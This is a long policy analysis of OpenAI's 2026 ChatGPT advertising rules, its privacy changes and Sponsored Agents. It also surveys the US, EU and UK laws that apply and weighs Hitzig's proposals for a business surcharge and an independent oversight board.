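In February OpenAI kept ads away from whole topics, but its November policy depends more on the user's situation. OpenAI bars ads from conversations that reveal "personal vulnerability", which it defines as a real person's emotional vulnerability or serious instability. Its examples are grief, loneliness, relationship distress, coercion, housing instability, a serious health condition, urgent legal jeopardy and serious financial hardship.

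OpenAI also bars ads when someone shows an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. It bars them in conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and in conversations about a specific person's significant mental distress.

This protects some people whom the February wording did not mention, such as a widow or a tenant facing eviction. But it covers less of health and politics. Someone who asks how much vitamin D adults need is discussing health without revealing a sensitive condition, so an ad could now appear below the answer. OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations involving political advocacy, persuasion, campaigning and mobilisation, but a student who asks how a parliamentary committee works would probably see ads. OpenAI says its examples are not exhaustive, so it may keep ads out of other conversations too.

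Vulnerability is arguably a better test than topic for preventing the harm Hitzig feared. Someone who writes about a divorce may need protection even if the request is for help with a letter, whereas someone comparing toothbrushes needs little. But vulnerability is much harder to recognise. Software has to decide whether hardship is "serious" or legal trouble "urgent", and OpenAI does not say where it draws those lines. A passing reference also doesn't necessarily rule out an ad, so the woman who mentions, while shopping for shoes, that she walks at night because she can't sleep might still see one.

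The narrower health rule also has commercial value. OpenAI now accepts some approved health advertisers in the United States, including hospitals, dentists, health insurers and sellers of medical tests and supplements. It may also approve ads for credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. It still prohibits ads for debt settlement, credit repair and health products that prey on distress or body image. OpenAI is allowing ads in conversations it once excluded while revenue is growing, which is a mild version of what Hitzig predicted. But OpenAI had said it would expand, and it is unclear from the policy whether the change was due to advertisers' demand or better safeguards.

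The man who told ChatGPT that he was panicking about his rent would now be explicitly protected in that conversation, because it reveals serious financial hardship. But the November policy still doesn't settle whether the system may use what he wrote to choose an ad the next evening, when he asks about headphones. Nothing in the new chat would make him look vulnerable, and an approved lender may advertise on ChatGPT.

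### Under-18s and people who don't log in

OpenAI's promise about children depends heavily on accounts. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, using "account-level age information and age prediction where available", according to its guide for advertisers. At launch, everyone who could see an ad had an account to check, because OpenAI limited the test to logged-in adults.

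OpenAI started showing ads to logged-out users in April. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that by May, advertisers in the United States could reach both logged-in and logged-out users. If a 15-year-old opens ChatGPT without logging in, OpenAI has no account age to check. It might be able to guess the user's age from the conversation, but a short question about trainers gives little evidence of age.

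OpenAI still applies the exclusion to accounts, as worded, but has dropped the condition that made it cover everyone. Of the relaxations, this one probably weakens a safeguard the most while leaving its wording almost unchanged. The change is partly offset because the system has no stored chat history to draw on for someone who never logs in.

### Changes to the privacy policy

OpenAI updated its US privacy policy on 30 April, and one change concerns data that leaves the company. When OpenAI announced its ads, it still stated in the policy that it did not "share" personal data for "cross-contextual behavioral advertising", as quoted in Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI’s Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds*. This kind of advertising is based on what someone does across different companies' sites and apps.

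Under the April policy, OpenAI may share limited data with "select marketing partners" to promote its own products. It does this on other companies' sites and apps in certain markets, according to an OpenAI help page. For example, a free user might see an ad for ChatGPT on a news site, and the marketing partner could learn that the user's browser had visited ChatGPT. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow*, a spokesperson said that OpenAI may share cookie or device IDs for people who do not opt out, but does not share conversations.

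OpenAI turned on marketing cookies by default for free users, who had to opt out themselves, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*. OpenAI also removed an assurance about sensitive data from the policy, but later restored it and called the removal an error.

The new policy does not authorise OpenAI to sell data to advertisers, and the data goes to companies that help OpenAI market itself. EMARKETER acknowledges that no sales are authorised, so it goes too far in calling the policy a departure from OpenAI's promise never to sell data to advertisers. But OpenAI did reverse a plain statement in its privacy policy within four months of announcing the ads. The reversal supports Hitzig's case only indirectly, because it concerns OpenAI's own marketing and not the ads in ChatGPT. It does show that the company will rewrite a privacy commitment when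 it wants to do something the old wording ruled out.

The other change concerns the data OpenAI receives from advertisers. OpenAI disclosed that advertisers might tell it about people's purchases, and that it would use this information to "measure and improve the effectiveness of ads". By June it was also using advertisers' information to personalise ads, according to the policy summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, a page that tracks changes to such documents. OpenAI likewise writes in its *Korea privacy policy* that this information helps it "show more relevant ads to Free and Go users".

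The word "personalise" suggests that OpenAI uses a person's purchases to choose which ads they see, not only to learn general patterns. After the shop reported a woman's shoe purchase, for example, she might see an ad for waterproof trousers. That would be hard to reconcile with the help page's phrase "stays within ChatGPT".

PPC Land considered the update "precisely the kind of structural step" that Hitzig had warned about. It does bring ChatGPT closer to older advertising platforms. But the January principles concerned what advertisers could get from OpenAI and did not mention the reverse. Accepting purchase data from advertisers therefore broke no published principle, though few people who read the principles would have expected it.

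### Customer lists and tailored ads

When the test began, OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". By August it was offering custom audiences, in which an advertiser supplies a list of people and OpenAI tries to match them to its users. A shoemaker could upload a list of everyone who bought boots last winter, then show an ad for waterproofing spray to those who use ChatGPT. It could also exclude those customers from an ad meant for new ones.

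OpenAI set rules for these lists in its *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published on 10 November. Advertisers must have collected the data themselves, not bought it from a data broker. They may not use the tools to identify ChatGPT users or infer sensitive information about them. They also may not upload data on health, religion, race, sexual orientation, political opinions or "financial distress".

Those guardrails restrict where the data comes from and what it is about more than how narrow a list can be. The terms set no minimum audience size, although OpenAI may enforce one in its software and reserves the right to reject any list. It is also unclear from the terms whether people who turn off personalised ads are removed from these audiences. Under the terms, advertisers provide the lists for developing and improving OpenAI's products in general, a much broader purpose than running one shop's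 campaign.

Given its ban on financial distress data, OpenAI evidently thinks a lender should not send it a list of people in financial trouble. But neither the terms nor the November ad policy similarly limits what OpenAI's own system may take from past chats, where people describe such trouble in detail. OpenAI may have an internal rule against this. Publishing such a rule would address much of Hitzig's concern.

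The November terms also cover AI tools that can adapt an ad to "the context of a user's interaction with OpenAI". Advertisers may not use them to reveal or imply access to private information about the user. An ad could stress a shoe's grip because someone is planning a wet walk, but it couldn't mention the fall she described last month. This rule spares people an unpleasant surprise and protects their privacy if someone else sees their screen. It also gives them fewer clues that OpenAI tailored the ad to them.

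### Sponsored Agents

OpenAI had suggested something like Sponsored Agents from the beginning, when its January post included a picture of a user asking questions of an ad for holiday cottages. In August, MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described an early version that could answer questions, recommend products and collect possible customers' contact details. In September, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents with selected advertisers in the United States.

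OpenAI describes a chat with a Sponsored Agent as distinct from ChatGPT's "independent answers" (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). By that description, Sponsored Agents are consistent with the promise of answer independence, which covers only ChatGPT's own answers. But the promise now covers a smaller share of what people read inside ChatGPT. In February a user could assume that any full conversation in ChatGPT was free of advertisers' influence, and now she has to check who is speaking. OpenAI's ad policy requires ads to be clearly distinguishable from the rest of ChatGPT, which is difficult when the ad is itself a chat. Users will depend heavily on the label, and experiments on chatbot advertising give little reason to be confident that they will notice it.

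Advertisers may also supply instructions and sales scripts for OpenAI's ad tools, which could make the agents more like the chatbot told to sell in the eBook experiment. The agents expand OpenAI's advertising without breaking its promises as long as they are clearly labeled and people have to click to reach them. OpenAI would break its promises if ChatGPT's own answers sent people to an agent without a click or a clear label.

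### What OpenAI has reported about trust

In March, only 45 days after the test began, OpenAI reported "no impact" on trust and cited this as a reason to expand beyond the United States. It did not publish the metrics, the number of people it measured, the size of any change or the comparison group.

Those details matter because "no impact" can mean that a study was too small to detect one. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI asked 1,000 people who saw ads and 1,000 who did not whether they trusted ChatGPT, and that about 80 per cent normally say yes. The margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points, so a real fall of 3 points could easily be reported as no impact. With 100,000 people in each group, the margin would shrink to about a third of a point. OpenAI has more than enough users for the larger study, but outsiders can't tell whether it ran one that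 large.

An average could also miss a fall in trust among the few people who see an ad soon after confiding in ChatGPT. The low dismissal rates OpenAI reported are ambiguous too, because people who ignore an ad don't dismiss it.

Trust is also an imperfect measure of the danger Hitzig described, because people who don't notice a chatbot steering them, like most of those in the eBook experiment, have no reason to trust it less. A fall in trust would be a bad sign for OpenAI, but trust could stay stable whether the ads were harmless or manipulated people without anyone noticing.

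In its next statement, at the end of August, OpenAI wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong" throughout the global rollout. This is a weaker claim than "no impact", because a measure can fall and still be strong, but it doesn't mean that trust fell.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can partly test OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers by comparing answers from Free accounts that see ads with answers from Free accounts that have opted out. If ChatGPT recommended a brand in 30 per cent of answers without ads and 33 per cent with them, researchers would need about 3,800 answers from each group to detect the difference reliably.

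That test would miss a change to the model itself, because both groups would receive answers from the same altered model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights pointed out that users can't audit whether OpenAI has tilted answers towards a product, because they can't see its training data or fine-tuning. Researchers could look for brands that ChatGPT recommends more often after they start advertising. But a company that buys ads often improves its website and seeks more press coverage at the same time, and either could lead ChatGPT to mention it more.

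The rules on sensitive conversations are also hard to check from outside. OpenAI reviews ads mostly with automated systems, passes some decisions to people and accepts reports from users. It concedes that "no review system is perfect" and says it investigates confirmed mistakes, but its policy includes no error rates. If, hypothetically, people had 100 million vulnerable conversations a week, a filter that recognised 99 per cent of them would miss a million. A few screenshots of badly placed ads would prove that mistakes happen, but not whether OpenAI was careless. To judge that, researchers would need to know the error rate and whether it rises as OpenAI admits more advertisers.

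Outsiders know even less about how OpenAI uses past chats and purchases to choose ads, how accurately it predicts age, and whether it considers time spent or ad income when it chooses a model for the Free and Go tiers. If OpenAI broke its promise on time spent, any one person's chats probably wouldn't show it. The evidence would be in OpenAI's internal targets and the results it uses to approve a new model. Such evidence became public after the GPT-4o update only because OpenAI and its employees described it.

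## What does the law already require of chatbot advertising?

Regulators can demand internal records that outsiders can't see. On 12 June 2026, a group of US state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including advertising, user engagement, health data and sycophancy, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). OpenAI's promises therefore don't depend only on its goodwill. But American law mostly holds a company to a promise only until the company withdraws it, and Hitzig wanted protections that OpenAI could not withdraw. European law comes closer to what she wanted, because some of its rules apply regardless of what a company has promised.

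### When a promise becomes enforceable

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely both to mislead people who are acting reasonably and to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose OpenAI secretly let a hotel chain pay for better treatment in ChatGPT's answers while its website still promised answer independence. Users would reasonably believe the promise, and many would care about it when choosing a chatbot, so the FTC would have a strong case once it found evidence of the payments. The FTC would find it harder to enforce the promise to put user trust above revenue, because OpenAI could defend almost any decision as good for trust.

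The law's main weakness is its penalties. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it, which is how Facebook came to pay $5 billion. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main way of winning refunds for consumers. A company considering breaking a promise for the first time may therefore expect a small penalty even if it is caught.

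States have their own laws against deceptive practices, and many allow fines for a first violation. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman under its law on 1 June, alleging that they misrepresented ChatGPT as safe. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists the remedies the state wants, including limits on the collection of children's data. Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as still under consideration in its latest entry. A state could bring a similar suit over ads in chats, though this one isn't about them.

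### Disguised ads

Under an FTC policy statement from 2015, an ad is deceptive if reasonable people wouldn't recognise it as an ad, even if everything in it is true. The label has to be easy to notice and understand, and close to the ad. OpenAI's labelled box below an answer probably meets this standard, while an unlabelled recommendation inside an answer would not. A Sponsored Agent is harder to judge. Compliance depends on whether people notice the label, so experiments like the one in which about half of participants missed a "Sponsored" link could be used as evidence against a company.

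FTC staff had also warned that companies could exploit people's emotional attachment to chatbots. The agency has since deleted that guidance, as Senator Ed Markey pointed out in his January letter to Altman (Markey, 2026). The deletion doesn't change the law, though it may reflect the agency's priorities.

A bill in Congress would make the labelling rules much more specific. Representative Seth Magaziner introduced it on 25 August, according to *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (Office of Representative Magaziner, 2026). The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a chatbot with more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose when a payment had influenced its answer, including when the influence was to leave a brand out. Users could ask whether any answer in the conversation was affected by payment. People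 injured by a violation could sue for their losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and courts could triple the award if the company acted knowingly.

The bill would probably cover Sponsored Agents, since it applies to answers a chatbot generates from a business's instructions. But it would do little about the ads that worry Hitzig most, because a company could still use years of private chats to choose which ad to show, as long as it labelled the ad clearly. The bill also defines sponsorship as a deal with a third party, so OpenAI could favour its own products without a label. Qiu and Mei distinguish this self-preferencing from paid advertising and suggest that competition law is the better remedy.

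Even where a disclosure rule applies, someone has to show that a payment changed the answer. Magaziner's bill would help by making companies keep an internal register of such deals. The bill has been referred to a committee and would take effect a year after becoming law.

### State privacy laws

About twenty states have general privacy laws that let people opt out of targeted advertising. In most of these states, the opt-out covers only ads based on activity across other companies' sites and apps, so it usually doesn't apply to ads chosen from what people type into ChatGPT. It is more useful for stopping ads based on the purchase data and customer lists that advertisers send to OpenAI.

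California's privacy law treats the contents of people's mail, emails and text messages as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient. ChatGPT users deliberately send their messages to OpenAI's product, so their chats probably get no extra protection just for being private. If a chat contains health information, the user can tell OpenAI to limit how it uses that information.

Several other states, including Virginia and Colorado, require consent before a company uses sensitive data such as a health diagnosis. Maryland goes further and allows such use only if it is strictly necessary for the product a person asked for, which would be very hard to argue about an ad. Washington requires separate consent to use health data for anything beyond the service requested, and people can sue over violations.

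Utah has come closest to regulating the practice Hitzig objects to. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists the state's HB 452 as restricting both ads within chats and the sharing of chat logs for advertising. But the law covers mental health chatbots, meaning those that offer something like therapy, so it probably doesn't apply to a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT, even when someone uses ChatGPT for that purpose.

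### Consent in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for every use of personal data, including reading a chat to choose an ad. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that Meta could not justify Facebook's personalised ads as necessary for its contract with users, or rely on its own business interests in place of their consent. An advertising business would in practice need explicit consent to use special categories of data, which include data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. People must be able to refuse consent, and to withdraw it as easily as they gave it.

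OpenAI's European launch suggests that these rules matter. Ads arrived in Europe in late August, as Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) had announced. According to Help Net Security, they were contextual, whereas Americans got personalised ads by default. OpenAI made the same promises in both places, so European law probably explains the difference, although the company may also have wanted to start cautiously.

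### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

On 31 August the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159 million, according to *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, by the law firm Burges Salmon.

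The DSA's strictest advertising rules probably don't cover an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. They ban ads based on profiling with special categories of data, and ads based on profiling children, but they apply only to "online platforms". These are services such as social networks that store what users post and spread it to the public. A search engine is a separate category, and a private chat isn't public.

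This could change, since Burges Salmon reports that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a hybrid service. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* also notes that ChatGPT's assistant, search, memory and advertising have no fixed boundaries between them.

The designation will also require OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks of its service, including those from the way it selects ads, and to pay for independent audits every year. In January the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights urged regulators to require such audits for AI advertising.

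OpenAI must also publish a searchable archive of its ads and give approved researchers access to data. The archive has to show who paid for each ad, the main criteria used to target it and how many people saw it. If the archive is detailed enough, outsiders could see whether lenders were targeting people based on their financial worries, but not which of a user's messages led to a particular ad.

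OpenAI does not have to comply with any of this until January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) gave the deadline as the end of November, but the Commission's own date is more reliable.

### Manipulation under the AI Act

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, also only where significant harm is likely. Fines can reach 7 per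 cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

A chatbot might break both rules if it talked a man who was panicking about his rent into a ruinous loan. The chatbot in the eBook experiment misled many people but probably wouldn't break either rule, because choosing a slightly different book is not a significant harm. The law also treats ordinary, lawful advertising as acceptable in itself. The AI Act bans the worst version of what Hitzig fears, but not the many small influences that might together do significant harm.

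### The United Kingdom

Britain kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the rule that a company must stop direct marketing to anyone who objects to it. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the competition regulator fine a company, without first going to court, up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for unfair practices such as hiding that something is an ad. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban on manipulation, and the DSA does not apply there.

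### Letters, investigations and new laws

Senator Markey wrote to OpenAI 18 days before Hitzig resigned, and sent similar letters to six other companies. He asked whether someone who discussed a crisis with ChatGPT would "later be served targeted advertisements informed by that interaction", even if no ad appeared at the time. This is the most important question that OpenAI's published ad policy leaves open. He asked for an answer by 12 February, three days after the ads began, but a senator's letter doesn't oblige a company to reply.

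The attorneys general have more power because they can subpoena the internal targets and test results that would show whether OpenAI had broken its promise about time spent. Their coalition has 42 members, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and that it had disallowed ads aimed at children, in a statement quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). A subpoena is a request for evidence, not an accusation, and no findings on advertising appear to be public.

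An earlier complaint concerned Meta, which announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads. Thirty-six organisations asked the FTC to investigate and suspend the plan, in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025). Meta had gone ahead by January, according to EPIC (2026), so OpenAI had little reason to expect the FTC to stop it from doing something similar.

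Gluck and Fryc counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026. Some would ban selling chat logs or using what people type for advertising, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). EPIC has drafted a model bill that would limit the use of chat logs for targeted ads and protect adults as well as children.

The measures that have advanced furthest mostly protect children. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's governor signed SB 1119, with OpenAI's support, on 10 September. According to an analysis written for the California Legislature before the final vote, the bill requires operators to prevent, among other things, the advertising of products to a child during a conversation.

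Senator Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act had passed a congressional committee by late August. His office says it would stop companies from profiling minors or using their chats for anything except responding to them and fixing safety problems.

OpenAI already doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, so such laws for minors would have little effect on its ad business. A similar rule for adults would stop it from using past chats to choose ads.

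Federal opposition may also slow state regulation of AI. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and in February the White House pressed Utah legislators to drop an AI transparency bill, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026). Older consumer-protection and privacy laws are probably less exposed to such challenges, because they aren't specifically about AI.

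### A bereavement, and an ad a week later

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that her mother has died and that she feels guilty for not visiting more. She sees no ad, as OpenAI's policy on grief requires. A week later she asks for help planning lunch for 20 relatives. Below the answer, she sees a labelled ad for an expensive memorial service, which the system chose because of the earlier chat.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Where it leaves a gap |
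|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, deception (US) | Only if the ad is disguised or contradicts a promise | OpenAI discloses that it may use past chats for ads |
| FTC Act, unfairness (US) | Only if she suffers substantial harm that she couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | She could have turned personalisation off |
| State privacy laws (US) | In some states, if the chat reveals a health condition | Grief alone usually isn't one |
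| GDPR (EU) | Yes, she would have to consent to personalised ads | One broad consent might cover the chat |
| DSA ban on sensitive profiling (EU) | Probably not | It covers platforms, and grief isn't a special category |
| AI Act (EU) | Only if significant harm is likely | Grief isn't among the listed vulnerabilities |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | Possibly | The seller doesn't know about her loss |

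How strongly the law protects the chat depends on what she wrote. If she mentioned that she had started taking antidepressants, the chat would contain her own health data, which both the GDPR and the stricter state laws protect much more strongly. If she wrote only about her mother's cancer, the GDPR might not treat that as sensitive, because it doesn't protect the data of people who have died. A remark about funeral prayers could reveal her religion, which is a special category of data under the GDPR.

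The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices fits the case best. When courts decide whether a seller has used undue influence, they consider whether it knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgment. Here the memorial company knows nothing about the woman, and only OpenAI's software has connected her loss to the ad. The privacy promise that keeps her chat from the advertiser therefore makes it harder to hold the advertiser responsible. A regulator could argue that OpenAI is the responsible business, but one labelled ad would be a weak test case.

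In the United States, she would probably have no legal claim. She might have found the ad useful, which is one reason lawmakers may hesitate to ban such ads. A narrower rule could bar companies from using conversations about grief, illness or debt to target later ads unless the person had specifically agreed.

### What a company can change by updating its policy

A US company can usually weaken a policy going forward if it clearly tells people about the change. OpenAI could allow ads beside more health questions, or drop its promise not to optimize ChatGPT for time spent. It could also drop its promise that ads don't influence answers and sell places in them, as long as it labelled those places as ads. No general US law requires a chatbot's advice to be independent of advertisers.

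The word "always" in OpenAI's promises complicates this a little. If OpenAI withdrew one, a regulator could argue that the company had misled people who relied on the promise, especially if internal documents showed that it was already planning the change when it made the promise. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

A company has less freedom with data it already holds. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. The FTC called this unfair, and took a similar view of changes Facebook made in 2009. In 2024 it warned AI companies against quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of data.

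This protects the archive only partly, because in those cases the company had overridden an earlier promise or privacy choice. A user who confided in ChatGPT in 2024 may have assumed that OpenAI would never use her words to help sell anything, but that assumption is much harder to enforce than a promise would be. The FTC would have to argue that OpenAI's silence was itself misleading. Hitzig's complaint that people spoke freely under a different understanding is therefore stronger as a moral argument than as a legal one.

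In the EU, a new privacy policy does not count as consent. To start using Europeans' past chats for ads, OpenAI would have to ask them, and their continued use of ChatGPT would not count as agreement. It could still show more or larger ads in each conversation without asking, but from January it will have to assess the risks before making changes likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

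## Would Hitzig's three alternatives work?

American law lets OpenAI change most of its promises, so Hitzig's alternatives can work only if they give the company less reason to change those promises or give someone else the power to block a change.

### A surcharge on business use

Her first proposal is a surcharge on business customers. In DT Next's *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, she gives the example of a property website that uses AI to write listings or valuation reports that employees used to write. The website would pay a surcharge on its AI bill to help fund free or cheap access for everyone else.

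Caribou's *Is compute the new airtime?* points out that cross-subsidies already help fund free AI features in products such as WhatsApp and Google Docs. Outsiders can't see those subsidies, but an explicit surcharge at OpenAI would let them check how much the company collected and whether it used the money to subsidize free users.

Her model is the Universal Service Fund, which collects money from American phone companies to keep phone and broadband service affordable for poor and rural customers. When AT&T was a regulated monopoly, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had it charge more on profitable routes to cover the costly ones. The appeals judge Edith Brown Clement (2026) recounts in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* that Congress opened the industry to competition in 1996 and replaced these hidden subsidies with explicit payments from every carrier.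 Hidden subsidies are hard to maintain under competition because a rival can offer the overcharged customers a lower price.

Like a phone company after 1996, OpenAI could lose customers if it alone added a surcharge. The property website could switch to Claude or Gemini, or run a free downloadable model on its own computers. Hitzig also mentions the charges that many states add to electricity bills to help poor households, but households can't easily get their electricity elsewhere. A large surcharge would probably need a law that applied to OpenAI's competitors too.

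### What the phone levy achieved, and why it keeps rising

The FCC sets the levy every quarter by dividing the fund's expected costs by the carriers' expected revenue from interstate and international service. FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) shows the calculation. The fund needed $2.003 billion, and carriers expected revenue of $7.222 billion. That revenue includes what customers pay towards the levy itself, so the FCC subtracts the $2.003 billion before dividing. It also takes off 1 per cent for money it won't manage to collect:

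2.003 ÷ ((7.222 − 2.003) × 0.99) = 38.8%

A customer with $10 of interstate phone charges could therefore pay up to $3.88 extra.

The fund paid out $8.45 billion in 2025, according to the *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Universal Service Administrative Company, which runs the fund. More than half went to networks in rural and other areas that are expensive to serve, where carriers reported having connected nearly 10 million locations. More than 8 million people had a discount on their phone or internet bill, usually up to $9.25 a month, through the Lifeline programme.

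It is less clear how many of those people would otherwise have gone without. A Senate Commerce Committee paper quotes an independent audit that found no evidence either way on whether Lifeline had improved access. An AI fund's effect would be just as hard to measure, because the number of people using ChatGPT for free doesn't show how many would have lost a useful chatbot without the subsidy.

The Universal Service Fund levy more than doubled in a decade, from 17.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2016 to 37.0 per cent in the same quarter of 2026. Neenan (2026) reports in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* that it is about to rise much further. The levy has risen mainly because the revenue subject to it has shrunk. *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) found that annual payments had stayed fairly stable as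 that revenue fell. Carriers pay the levy on phone calls but not on broadband, which now brings in most of their money. According to the Internet Society, adding broadband could have cut a levy of 34.5 per cent to about 3 or 4 per cent.

Hitzig's surcharge could run into this problem sooner, because she would apply it to "high-value labour at scale that was once the job of human employees". A property website founded last year may never have employed anyone to write listings, and an older one could say that its staff still write them and only use AI to check the spelling. Charging every large company a percentage of its AI bill would be cruder but much harder to avoid. Schneier on Security's *The AI Dividend* (2023) proposed something similar. Large technology companies would pay for what their models produce, with small businesses exempt, but the money would go to all Americans instead of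 funding free access.

Some policy analysts reject such levies. Kane and Scherer (2025), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, want Congress to pay for universal service from general taxation, because a tax on one industry needs a higher rate to raise the same amount. That objection applies to AI as well. The counterargument is that a dedicated levy doesn't depend on Congress renewing it in each year's budget, which matters to anyone planning a service years ahead.

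How a fund pays out also affects its cost. The economists Dubey, Rabbani and Pinto (2026) found that a telecoms subsidy cost much less when it covered a percentage of the price than when it capped what the recipient paid. An AI fund that reimbursed OpenAI for everything it spent on free users would give the company little reason to serve them cheaply. A fixed payment per user would avoid that, but OpenAI might then save money by giving free users a worse model.

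### Two legal challenges to the fund

In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress had unconstitutionally handed over its power to set the levy, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Preserves Federal Universal Service Program* (2025). The Supreme Court reversed the ruling six to three in June 2025. It held that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and that the FCC used the private administrator only for advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*.

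On 15 October 2026, the same challengers won with a different argument. Clement held that the FCC had broken a law on government corporations by creating the administrator in 1997 without specific permission from Congress, and struck down the levy for the last quarter of 2025. The ruling directly affects only that quarter, but Lide and Stokes (2026) point out in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* that its reasoning could apply to later ones. Carriers must keep paying for now, and consumer groups plan to challenge the decision.

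The 2025 decision is encouraging for an AI levy because it lets Congress leave the exact rate to an agency. The 2026 decision suggests that Congress should also create the fund's administrator by name. Neither decision helps a regulator start an AI levy without a new law.

### The levy OpenAI would need

OpenAI doesn't publish how much of its roughly $50 billion in annualised revenue comes from businesses. Suppose it is $20 billion. To replace the ads' latest annualised run rate of $3 billion, OpenAI would need a surcharge of:

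$3 billion ÷ $20 billion = 15%

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts. The last column shows the result if a law also covered $50 billion of other companies' business sales, another invented figure.

| Money to raise each year | OpenAI alone ($20 billion) | Whole industry ($70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, the ad run rate in August | 5% | 1.4% |
| $3 billion, the latest ad run rate | 15% | 4.3% |
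| $5.5 billion, the earlier guess at the cost of free users | 27.5% | 7.9% |
| $17 billion, one magazine's estimate of ChatGPT's running costs | 85% | 24% |
| $100 billion, OpenAI's ad target for 2030 | 500% | 143% |

The $17 billion figure comes from Jacobin's *The Era of Cheap AI Is Over* (2026) and covers paying subscribers as well as free users, so free access alone would cost less. The last row makes the levy look less workable than it may be, because business sales will probably also be much larger by 2030. Still, a surcharge could plausibly replace the revenue from OpenAI's current ads, but not from the ad business it hopes to build.

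These rates also assume that customers don't react. If a 15 per cent surcharge led customers to take a tenth of their business elsewhere, OpenAI would collect $2.7 billion instead of $3 billion and lose $2 billion in sales. It would save the cost of serving those customers, but the surcharge would still bring in much less than it appears to. An industry-wide levy would drive away fewer customers, but it would also have to support free users of Claude and Gemini, which would push the rate back up.

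Even if the surcharge Hitzig proposes for businesses were well designed, OpenAI could collect it and keep selling personalised ads, because the extra income wouldn't make ad income less attractive. The surcharge would protect users from manipulation only if OpenAI had to give something up to get the money.

### A board that could refuse

Hitzig's second proposal accepts ads but would give a board of independent experts and users' representatives binding authority over which conversation data OpenAI may use for targeted ads, which policy changes count as material, and what the company tells users.

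Suppose OpenAI wanted to choose people's ads based on what they had written about their debts a week earlier. OpenAI can currently make that decision privately. Under Hitzig's proposal, it would have to bring the plan to the board, probably with test results, and drop it if the board refused. The board could also have ruled on whether the marketing cookies OpenAI turned on by default in April were a material change.

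She cites two partial precedents, German co-determination and Meta's Oversight Board. Large German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints, monitors and can dismiss the managers. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 workers and half of it in those with more than 2,000. In most of the larger companies, the chair has a second vote to break ties, and the shareholders can choose the chair if they and the workers disagree. So workers can't outvote united shareholders even with half the seats.

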